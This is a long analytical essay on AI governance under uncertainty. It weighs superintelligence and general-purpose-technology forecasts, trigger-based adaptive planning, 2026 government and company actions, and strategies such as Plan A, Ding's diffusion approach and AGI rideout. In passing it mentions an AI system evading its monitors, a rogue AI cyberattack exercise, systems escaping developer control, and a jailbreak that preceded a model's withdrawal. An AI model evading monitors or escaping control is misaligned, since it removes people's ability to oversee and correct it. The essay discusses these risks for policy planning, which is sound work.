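In November 2025, the signatories of the joint statement thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best humans on all the main benchmarks of the time. That forecast looks sound and perhaps too cautious. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent on SWE-Bench, a test of software repair that Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, regards as effectively saturated. Models still have some room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent on it in November, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model.

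The two camps disagree about what benchmark saturation means. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model can beat people at a benchmark's coding problems and still be unable to do a software engineer's job. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think the gap between benchmark performance and job performance is real but smaller, and they treat some research engineering benchmarks as important evidence of how close automated AI research is.

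The signatories also said they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. It is too early to judge that expectation. Wiblin reports that AI managers still struggle in experiments where they run a real café and a real shop.

Their forecast most likely to be proved wrong was that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". By July 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, according to the notes for Wiblin's episode. In November, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The Riemann hypothesis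 was also proved with AI that month. On 4 December, OpenAI published papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported.

People contributed the questions, some of which mathematicians had worked on for decades. In the Aaronson-Ambainis case, people also built the system, but it found the proof itself. Human experts then read and understood the proof, as Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, and the proof-checking program Lean certified it.

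If a new theorem counts as science, and finding its proof counts as independent discovery, the forecast failed more than two years early. A defender could reply that an independent scientist also chooses which questions to ask, or that science means theories tested by experiment. Both replies are reasonable, but they would be more convincing if the signatories had included these criteria in the forecast.

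Both camps signed the forecast, so its failure counts against both, though probably slightly more against the general-purpose-technology view. The *AI 2027* signatories agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029, so they had allowed more for surprises. But Narayanan and Kapoor's bottlenecks matter least in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without any real-world trial. Comparable discoveries by AI in medicine within a few years would be much stronger evidence against their account.

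### Secrecy, delay and rival readings

The most informative data on automated research belong to the companies developing it. They gain from impressive figures when raising money, and may prefer modest ones when legislators are paying attention. Suppose a real acceleration is 60 percent likely under the superintelligence view and 20 percent likely under the general-purpose technology view, and a company always announces one if it happens. If the company never announced a false one, its announcement would raise the funder's credence in the superintelligence view from 40 percent to 67 percent. If it would also publish an equally impressive figure half the time when there was no acceleration, the announcement would raise that credence to only 47 percent.

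People's honest reports of how much AI helps them can also be wrong. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial, published by METR in 2025, in which experienced software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. According to Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, a more recent METR trial suggested that AI tools made developers faster, but it had methodological problems.

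Public successes are a biased sample of what AI agents attempt. For example, agents made four recent improvements in an open competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) cautions that failed attempts leave no public record, and that the models may have seen the winning ideas in their training data.

Companies also choose when to publish. In the interview that Mogensen and Stockton summarise, Ajeya Cotra of METR points out that a company could hold back its best system and release one only slightly better than its rivals' products, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Of the 20 participants in Field and colleagues' study who took a clear position on whether companies would release AI that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected public release. Because a hidden acceleration would look the same from outside as none, an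 analyst who sees no acceleration should lower the credence by less than the earlier calculation implied.

Cotra would like companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores every three months. She would also like them to report the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, because that shows how much control people have handed over. A third party could combine the companies' figures to protect commercial secrets, but she thinks there are so few companies that readers could guess which figures belonged to which company.

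Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments on sensitive matters such as computing use and subversion incidents. Cotra prefers publication, because a small government agency might misread the data or fail to convince anyone in time. She compares confidential reporting to a pandemic in which only governments could see the case numbers. Her argument is strong for general measures of research speed, which outside experts could help interpret, but weaker for a report that describes how a system evaded its monitors.

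Economic statistics have a different weakness, which is that they arrive late and describe averages. The time horizon of the best models has been doubling every four months. At that rate, a study that takes a year to publish describes models with an eighth of the time horizon of the best models at publication. The Danish results end before coding agents became useful. Official statistics will eventually show whether AI has transformed the economy, but they could miss an acceleration inside a few companies.

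People who agree on the figures can still interpret them differently. In the comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts, Lifland treated AI companies' revenue as a sign that businesses were adopting AI quickly. The newsletter's author agreed that the revenue was enormous for such a young technology, but thought it was low for systems with such high benchmark scores and took that as a sign of obstacles.

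They also disagreed about the speed-up of AI research. Early in 2026, the *AI 2027* team had graded its own predictions and found that events overall were moving about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, but it scored the research speed-up at only 17 percent. The newsletter's author considered the speed-up the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that the score was low mainly because the team now thought it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the trend had started from a lower point but had roughly the expected slope.

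*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the same split among people who watch AI researchers using AI. Some see the beginning of a feedback loop, while others see humans directing the work and using AI as an ordinary tool.

New figures would be easier to interpret if each side said beforehand how likely they were under each view. If Lifland and a critic had both done this in January for $65 billion of revenue, they could have seen at once whether the figure favoured either view. The Forecasting Research Institute does something similar on a larger scale through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters for detailed predictions six months, one year and five years ahead, including whether companies will report that AI has slowed their hiring. The institute can then compare the predictions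 with events to see whose view of AI has been more accurate.

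## Changing strategy as evidence arrives

If evidence raises a funder's credence in superintelligence from 40 to 67 percent, the budget formula with square-root returns and equal stakes increases the share of money for that view from 31 to 80 percent. No foundation could move half its grants and staff in a week. To make the change, it would need projects worth funding, people to run them, and a board that had already agreed what evidence would be enough. Legislatures also have difficulty changing laws quickly. Planners who prepare for rising seas have worked on this problem for more than a decade, and much of their method suits AI, although they usually have far more time.

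### Planning by pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposes a way to plan when nobody can predict the conditions a policy will face. The planner commits to a few early actions and works out in advance what could replace them. The paper applies the method to the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores much of the fresh water in the Netherlands.

The planner starts by defining success and listing the main uncertainties. In the Dutch case, success meant a hundred years without floods, with water shortages no more than once a decade and no harm to nature. The planner then tests the present policy against a range of scenarios, lists actions that could fix its shortcomings, and estimates how long each action would keep working. Haasnoot and colleagues call the end of that period the action's "sell-by date", which differs between scenarios. A rough estimate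 of it is enough. Haasnoot and colleagues expected Dutch water policy to be good enough for about 30 years, and improvements to add about ten more. Raising the lake's water level by 1.1 metres each spring would work beyond 2100, but it would cost much more and harm wildlife.

Next, the planner links the actions into pathways, so that a new action begins when the previous one expires. A government can switch between pathways at certain points. The planner chooses two to four pathways that suit people with different outlooks. In the Dutch example, believers in government control preferred to manage the lake's level, environmentalists preferred to reduce demand for water, and believers in markets preferred new technology such as drought-tolerant crops. All three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step.

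The planner then decides what to monitor and sets triggers, the values at which somebody must review or change the policy. Some cheap actions are worth taking early because they keep later ones possible. The Netherlands would not need a much higher lake before about 2080, but planning rules could meanwhile prevent building on land that a higher lake would flood. Finally, the government carries out the immediate actions, begins monitoring, and keeps the other actions ready.

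A trigger has to come well before the sell-by date, because the next policy takes time to put in place. It also has to be based on something measurable. Peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a lasting change would be hard to detect, whereas sea level and land use change gradually.

So far, the method's results don't justify its popularity. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant et al., 2024) reviewed 238 papers. Eighteen identified indicators to monitor, and 13 set trigger values, mostly for computer models. It found that planners had helped officials think further ahead and notice decisions that would close off later options, but that governments had fully carried out few of the pathways. Most planning law is written for fixed plans, officials hesitate to leave developers uncertain about future rules, and politicians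 with short terms face pressure from people who want to build now. AI companies and their regulators have similar incentives.

### A pathway for AI

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers in their RAND report. Planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The table shows how a government might build these triggers into a pathway. Its other entries are illustrative.

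| Policy | When to begin | What to prepare beforehand | When the option expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret package, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Now | Staff who can interpret the reports | When AI systems can defeat the oversight |
| Limits on automated research at frontier developers | When either RAND trigger occurs and a review confirms the danger | A law, trained inspectors, and procedures for pausing work in data centres | When officials can no longer stop the systems, or developers beyond their reach have caught up |
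| Open release of frontier models | When AI has done over half of AI research for a year without a marked acceleration, and safety tests show no severe danger | Repairs to widely used software | No fixed date, but nobody can reverse it |

The first trigger may be close. Suppose a multiweek project is one that would take a person at least 80 hours. The best models' time horizon was 12 to 24 hours in July 2026. If it kept doubling every four months, it would reach 80 hours between about February and June 2027, though dependable performance would come later.

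A law that took 18 months to draft, pass and bring into force would be ready by then only if work on it had begun in the second half of 2025. An indicator that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold in 18 months, so to have the law in force when models reached a time horizon of 80 hours, legislators would have needed to start when the horizon was about three and a half hours. The trigger for preparing a policy can therefore look far too early compared with the trigger for using it.

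The second trigger needs a better definition before anyone can use it. Anthropic's August estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its research seems to put the company halfway to the trigger, and another six months of growth at the same pace would take it past 50 percent by February 2027. But leading work under supervision may not count as substantially automating it, and the estimate covers only one company. If officials wait until a developer reports 51 percent before they settle the definition, everyone involved will already know which definition favours them.

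Sarma and colleagues want triggers to prompt a reassessment and warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people disagree about how much it matters when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, by contrast, recommends automatic controls where uncertainty is high. Certain capabilities or patterns of incidents in a public body's AI would immediately trigger stricter access rules, independent review or suspension.

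Whether a response should be automatic or subject to review depends on how easily a government could undo it. Extra reporting or a visit from auditors does little harm if the alarm is false, so it can be automatic. A national limit on research could do a lot of harm, so officials should review it first. To ensure that the review leads to more than a meeting, it should have a deadline, a named person in charge, and a default that takes effect if officials reach no decision.

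Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on demonstrated capabilities, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. They would adjust help for displaced workers in response to measured job losses and wages. But retraining programmes and stronger unemployment insurance take years to build, so a government would have to set them up before the losses appear and expand them afterwards.

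### What waiting is worth

The harm table for the three policy packages can show when waiting for evidence is worthwhile. Suppose the probability of superintelligence is 40 percent. The government starts with the no-regret package, then switches to restriction or to spreading AI when it receives a reliable signal about which future is coming. Switching adds 5 units of harm, and if superintelligence comes, the delay adds another 10.

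Expected harm of waiting = 0.4 × (20 + 5 + 10) + 0.6 × (10 + 5) = 23

Keeping the no-regret package permanently has an expected harm of 33, and being able to switch reduces that by 10 units. The government should therefore accept at most 10 units of harm from monitoring and keeping both options ready.

Now suppose the superintelligence harms are ten times larger, and the signal comes too late to use if superintelligence is coming. If superintelligence is not coming, the government can still switch to spreading AI. Waiting then has an expected harm of 0.4 × 450 + 0.6 × 15 = 189, compared with 116 for restricting AI at once. Waiting is a good strategy only if, when superintelligence is coming, the signal arrives early enough for the government to act on it.

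The government could also restrict AI first and relax the restrictions if it learned that superintelligence was not coming. The last row of the table assumes that the temporary restriction would do 10 units of harm in that case, in addition to the 5 for switching.

| Strategy | Expected harm with original stakes and a timely signal | Expected harm with tenfold stakes and a late warning of superintelligence |
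|---|---|---|
| Restrict at once, permanently | 44 | 116 |
| Spread at once, permanently | 42 | 366 |
| No-regret package, permanently | 33 | 195 |
| No-regret package, then switch | 23 | 189 |
| Restrict, then relax | 23 | 95 |

Restricting first looks best in the tenfold case, but it depends on restrictions that work and that officials will lift. Even then, companies that the rules drove out of business might not return. If the temporary restriction did 30 units of harm instead of 10, the last row would rise to 35 and 107. Restricting first would then be worse than the no-regret package with the original stakes, but still the best choice with tenfold stakes.

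The signal also has to be accurate. Suppose the stakes are the original ones, the signal points to the correct future with probability *r*, and the government always follows it. The expected harm of waiting is then 77 − 54*r*. If the signal is right 80 percent of the time, the expected harm is about 34, slightly more than if the government never switched. Following the signal in both directions is worthwhile only if it is right more than about 81 percent of the time. None of the indicators available in 2026 is clearly that accurate.

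A government can wait too long to switch to restriction. If it switches after a correct warning, the remaining harm is 25 plus whatever the delay adds, compared with 45 if it stays with the no-regret package. Once the delay would add more than 20, restriction is no longer worth adopting, even if the government is certain that superintelligence is coming. A plan should include a best estimate of when switching will stop being worthwhile.

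### American action on model releases

According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency in June 2026 to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. On 8 June, Just Security pointed out that the order neither created compulsory licensing nor cited a law that would have allowed compulsory licensing.

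Four days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July. In the meantime, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

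Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the withdrawal apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Officials had no formal testing process and no agreed or published threshold for deciding that a model was too dangerous. Because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive. If officials had published a threshold beforehand, outsiders could have checked whether they also applied it to other companies.

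The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner still listed as open questions which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it.

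Even if the framework contains sensible triggers, a developer can't prepare for one it doesn't know about, and the public can't tell when officials have ignored one. Officials have a reason to keep the exact tests secret, since a developer that knew them could train its models to pass. But they could publish the types of capability that concern them, who measures them, and what happens when a model exceeds the limit.

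The June intervention was fast, and the models were available again within 19 days, so governments are not always too slow to act on AI. But officials were unprepared. They relied on a law designed for another purpose and acted after customers had started to use the models. With a testing process and a suitable legal power already in place, they could have acted just as quickly before release.

### Anthropic's training delay

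On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei made the announcement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel to his September essay calling for slower AI development.

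*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He said that no incident prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

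This was closer to a trigger than anything the US government did in June. Anthropic set a condition for training, found that it had not met the condition, and waited. But it had adopted the condition only recently, and outsiders cannot judge from Amodei's description of a "higher standard" whether the company has reached it. The standard will have served as a trigger if training starts only once the work is good enough, but if training starts in January regardless of progress, the company will have taken a fixed break. An independent auditor with access to the standard could tell the public which happened.

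Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the decision does not bind Anthropic's competitors, so the delay may use up much of the company's lead and barely change when somebody builds a dangerous system. Amodei emphasised a different benefit, better security and alignment for the model Anthropic eventually trains.

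OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own model training earlier in the year, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

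Some proposals would turn such decisions into rules. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's essay includes principles for legislation, including evaluators who work inside companies with an employee's access and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting with domestic regulation, although the group's more ambitious plan puts international coordination first. A government could draft and debate either kind of rule now and bring it into force later, as the pathways method recommends.

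### Rehearsing decisions under pressure

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, officials and experts respond to an imagined AI crisis. By the time RAND published its first report on them, the team had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, a team member. That is about 13 people per session.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible if a rogue AI was responsible and had already spread widely. Participants asked for faster analysis of attacks, sturdier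 infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

Another scenario begins when a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants. The participants' recommendations depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI had transformed biological threats or merely increased them, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who misuse them. These judgements resemble the disputes between the two views of AI. People who haven't settled such questions before an emergency are likely to argue about them during it.

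In a third scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year, and an American company claims to have built it already. Across six sessions, participants needed a credible way to verify the company's claim. A trigger based on AI capability is of little use unless someone the government trusts can measure that capability within days.

These findings are good evidence of what experienced people think they would lack in a crisis, but weaker evidence of how a government would behave, because the participants had two hours, faced no real consequences, and worked from scenarios RAND had written. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. The published findings also don't show that triggers improve decisions. RAND could test this by giving half the groups a response plan with triggers and comparing how quickly and consistently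 the two halves act.

### How adaptive plans fail

People can notice that AI has crossed a threshold and still not act. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks designed to last for years, but that no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Nobody had decided in advance how to respond to those milestones, so each one soon seemed normal.

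*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use internal capability thresholds that require stronger safeguards. But companies also have reasons to avoid firm commitments. Precise triggers limit managers' freedom and expose the trade-offs they make, while false alarms damage a company's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards. Anthropic's policy has allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This protects Anthropic from losing to a careless rival, but it also lets the least careful developer weaken the others' commitments.

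Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for particular scenarios. Each plan would state what would make the organization act, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside. The organization might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. In experiments that Mengesha cites, groups that wanted to cooperate still contributed too little to prevent a disaster when they did not know where the danger threshold lay. Knowing each other's plans might reduce that problem for AI companies. But a bond would be a weak incentive for a company that expected to gain far more by continuing.

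Waiting for a trigger also doesn't work when a decision can't be reversed, like an open-weight release. The evidence has to come before the release, because a later trigger can affect only the next model. Some opportunities to act are temporary too. When planners in New Zealand offered residents near the Hutt River a sequence of flood defences, the residents asked for the largest change immediately, because the money was available and might not be later. Supporters of an AI law may face the same choice after a major incident, when legislators are briefly willing to act and the agreed trigger is still a year away.

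The opposite mistake is to change strategy because of one product. An impressive launch, a disappointing one or a single jailbreak can dominate the news but reveal little about which view is right. A second, independent measurement helps. In the example with the original stakes, if it raises the signal's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent without further delay, the expected harm of waiting falls from about 34 to 28. If the danger is too urgent to wait for a second measurement, officials can adopt a narrow restriction that expires after 60 days unless they renew it with better evidence.

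Institutions may also respond too slowly even when everyone accepts the evidence. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The Dutch Delta Programme, one of the best examples of adaptive planning, has a legal basis and long-term funding, but it reviews its plan only every six years, enough time for a quantity that doubles every four months to double 18 times. Xavier suggests reviews every three or six months, which would at least keep pace with recent progress.

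Legislatures can save time by passing a law that takes effect only when a trigger is met, but they have to write it precisely. American courts have rejected adaptive plans for water management because agencies did not specify how they would meet their legal duties, according to Haasnoot and colleagues. An AI law that merely told an agency to respond as circumstances required might be rejected for the same reason. A safer law would name the indicator, the body that measures it, the powers that come into force, and the conditions under which they lapse.

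Even a well-drafted law with quarterly reviews could not keep up with an intelligence explosion that took a few weeks. Governments that take that possibility seriously need some protections in force before any trigger is met, such as security for model parameters, inspectors with access to internal research, and a tested procedure for stopping a training run.

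## How existing strategies deal with the uncertainty

Officials and funders usually choose among other people's published plans instead of writing their own. Five questions help to compare those plans. Which view of AI do the planners assume? Which actors would have to cooperate? What happens if that view is wrong? What evidence should make people change course? Can anyone undo the results?

A plan can do badly on one of these questions and still be worth following. Someone who is confident that superintelligence is near may accept a plan that would otherwise be a serious mistake, as long as they know what they are risking.

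### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its recommendation for avoiding the disaster in that scenario. *AI 2040*, better known by its subtitle, *Plan A*, is another detailed scenario, in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI research, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises an interview in which Kokotajlo explained the deal's four principles. Governments would gain time by banning rapid intelligence explosions. Companies would publish their training methods and the activity of their research data centres, though customers' conversations would stay private. Several companies in several countries would reach similar capabilities, so none would have an overwhelming lead. Finally, the two governments would keep progress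 reversible. Chips would accumulate during the slowdown, and if the deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Each side would therefore hold a switch to disable the other's new data centres, or the two would build them in third countries, where either could destroy the other's without attacking its territory.

*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains how two governments that expect each other to cheat could still enforce a deal. Because there are so few chip makers, inspectors could ensure that new chips went only to licensed customers. Investigators could find most existing chips in large data centres and trace the rest through sales records. The governments would then move the chips to licensed sites, where each could monitor the other's work with devices that should take a year or two to develop.

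Alexander expects investigators to miss about 1.5 percent of the chips. The AI Futures Project's own estimate, as quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, is that a competent Chinese effort could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent if it started a year before the deal. The team calculates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

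The two governments would together raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts. AI systems at that level would then work on alignment in guarded data centres, and the pause could last until alignment was solved.

The best argument for Plan A is that it deals with the fear of a rival that keeps governments going in *AI 2027*. A pause by the United States alone would not remove that fear, but a verified pause by both the United States and China might. China would have a reason to accept because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Plan A gives three reasons for not proposing a much longer delay: arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually, hidden chips become more dangerous with time, and better algorithms may one day let someone train a dangerous system on ordinary university hardware.

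Some of the plan would be useful even if the rest failed. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves. Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. His shorter list of measures includes tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to use perhaps 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research.

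The full plan's writers give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt it. On those figures, the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is between 4 and 17 percent. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo says it is still good to recommend the right course to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a fair defence of publishing the plan, but a funder who supports it also needs to pay for preparations that would help if no deal is reached.

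If superintelligence isn't near, AI would seldom reach the ceiling, so the harm would come mainly from the measures needed to enforce it. Companies would have less reason to invest in research that they had to publish, inspectors would control the supply of chips, and each government would have the means to disable much of the other's computing. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, but he says that people who don't should oppose Plan A and anything like it. Alexander likewise writes that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". The full deal counts as a conflicting policy that contains several no-regret measures.

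Public support for the plan depends on the same forecast. In the scenario, output grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Governments use the new wealth to pay every citizen a large dividend, which gives people a reason to support the arrangement. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that mainstream economists expect growth of about 3 percent a year to continue. If they are right, there would be no such dividend to make years of restrictions popular. Mowshowitz thinks the plan would survive a much smaller economic boom, but he doesn't claim that it would make sense without rapid AI progress.

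Timing is another difficulty. In the scenario, a president chooses the plan in 2028 or 2029, but Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Secret projects become more dangerous if the deal begins after AI has taken over much of the research, so governments would have to act before they had the best evidence for doing so.

### Ding's marathon

In *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), a RAND paper, Jeffrey Ding argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. Many national security officials imagine a short race to artificial general intelligence that somebody will win within a few years. Ding expects a long competition between countries to spread AI through their economies, and most of his paper explains how the United States could compete.

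Ding's evidence comes from earlier technological revolutions. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, summarised in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), compares Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. It argues that countries gained lasting power more from using a technology across the whole economy than from inventing it. Before the First World War, for example, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States was better at training the mechanical engineers who could improve production in many industries. Ding (2023) applied the same test to China in his US Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He judged China far from being a science and technology superpower because its ability to spread new technology lagged behind its ability to invent.

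A diffusion strategy relies on employers, schools and universities, which have little role in Plan A. Much of the strategy would be valuable whether or not superintelligence arrives. Workers who can use AI well and notice its mistakes are useful either way, and employers and schools can train them without predicting when it will arrive.

The arrival of very capable AI would not by itself prove Ding wrong. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a later RAND paper on AI competition, describes Ding's marathon as beginning at the sprint's finish line, since a country with advanced AI still has to put it to use. Ding's strategy fails if the first country to build superintelligence uses it to stop everyone else from competing, or if the system escapes human control. A large number of well-trained workers would help little in either case.

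Spreading AI also does harm if officials put misaligned systems in charge of power grids or ministries, so the strategy needs the joint statement's rule against giving AI control of critical systems. A government can easily end a training programme, but it is much harder to remove AI from an organisation whose staff have forgotten how to do the work.

Plan A and Ding's strategy have different origins but partly agree. Kokotajlo, like Ding, wants AI to spread widely, and says it would be better if companies automated other people's jobs before their own researchers'. They disagree about whether governments should hold back frontier AI development while the rest of the economy catches up. If AI research accelerated sharply and the leading country's advantage kept growing despite wide adoption elsewhere, that would be a strong reason to reconsider Ding's strategy.

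### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy meant to prevent disaster whatever course the technology takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. The strategy doesn't try to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller worry that states will take desperate risks because they expect the first state to develop artificial general intelligence to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

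Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War, when nuclear rivalry became more stable once each superpower's weapons could survive a first strike. They want a similarly resilient AI industry, along with forces that can counter an enemy's rapidly changing AI weapons. A rival's breakthrough would then be less of an emergency, and an attack on American data centres would achieve less. The actors who matter most are defence officials and the companies that run data centres, networks and power supplies.

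An anonymous blog critique, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), objects that nuclear weapons don't improve themselves, while artificial general intelligence might. A country can't prepare for weapons that a superintelligence has yet to invent the way it can for known missiles. This objection is strong if one state pulls ahead within months and stays ahead, but much weaker if rivals remain close or progress takes years. Even in a faster transition, resilience might give a country more time. The strategy is also aimed mainly at hostile states, so it offers less protection against an American system that escapes its developer.

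Few of these preparations would be wasted if superintelligence never came, since stronger power grids and better-protected data centres are useful anyway. New weapons are a partial exception, because a rival may respond by building more of its own. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, another RAND researcher, proposes adding reassurance and mutual restraint to resilience, and presents the combination as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

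Mazarr and Agachi (2025) argue in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* that the US government has plans for promoting AI technology but has paid little attention to how AI will affect the country as a whole. They expect AI to change the balance of power between nations, though perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim. After surveying existing strategy documents, they sketch six archetypal strategies and identify several no-regret steps as a foundation for a comprehensive strategy. The archetypes let officials compare whole strategies, which is useful because a measure that makes sense in one may undermine another. The government can start on the no-regret steps before it chooses a strategy.

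### Endurance and accidents

Jackson divides national competition in AI into five races. Countries compete to develop artificial general intelligence, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the international market for AI, and to use it for military and intelligence work. The fifth race is to avoid a decline in safety standards that ends in a large disaster.

Jackson thinks resilience could help a country in all five. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many of the same measures to reduce harm, but Jackson treats them as a way to beat competitors. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts are tightly connected. AI agents act quickly and unpredictably inside such systems, so Jackson expects accidents to become normal. He cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of companies that already use AI. Almost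 a quarter used AI agents at least moderately, but only a fifth had a mature system for governing autonomous ones.

Jackson focuses on net benefit, the gain from AI minus the damage. He describes four scenarios between radical abundance and human extinction. Advanced AI brings large benefits in all of them, but the damage varies. He compares AI incidents to fires, some of which start small and spread, like an untended campfire in a dry forest, while others are large from the start, like a factory fire. Resilience mainly protects profits in the better scenarios, but in the worse ones failures spread through infrastructure, supply chains and labour markets, and the ability to recover may decide whether an organisation or even a state survives.

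Jackson claims that a country could lose the sprint to advanced AI and still come out ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries each gain 10 units a year from AI once they adopt it. The first adopts it immediately and loses 6 units a year to accidents and misuse, so it keeps 4. The second spends three years preparing, then loses only 3 units a year and keeps 7. After seven years, both have accumulated 28 units, and from then on the second country leads.

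The result changes if the benefits grow every year while each country loses the same share of them. If the second country has to repeat the first one's progress from the beginning, it eventually overtakes only if growth is below about 20 percent a year. But if it can copy the first country's latest technology on the day it adopts AI, it takes the lead in the fifth year even if the benefits double annually. Jackson's strategy therefore depends on how easily one country can copy another, as well as on how fast AI progresses.

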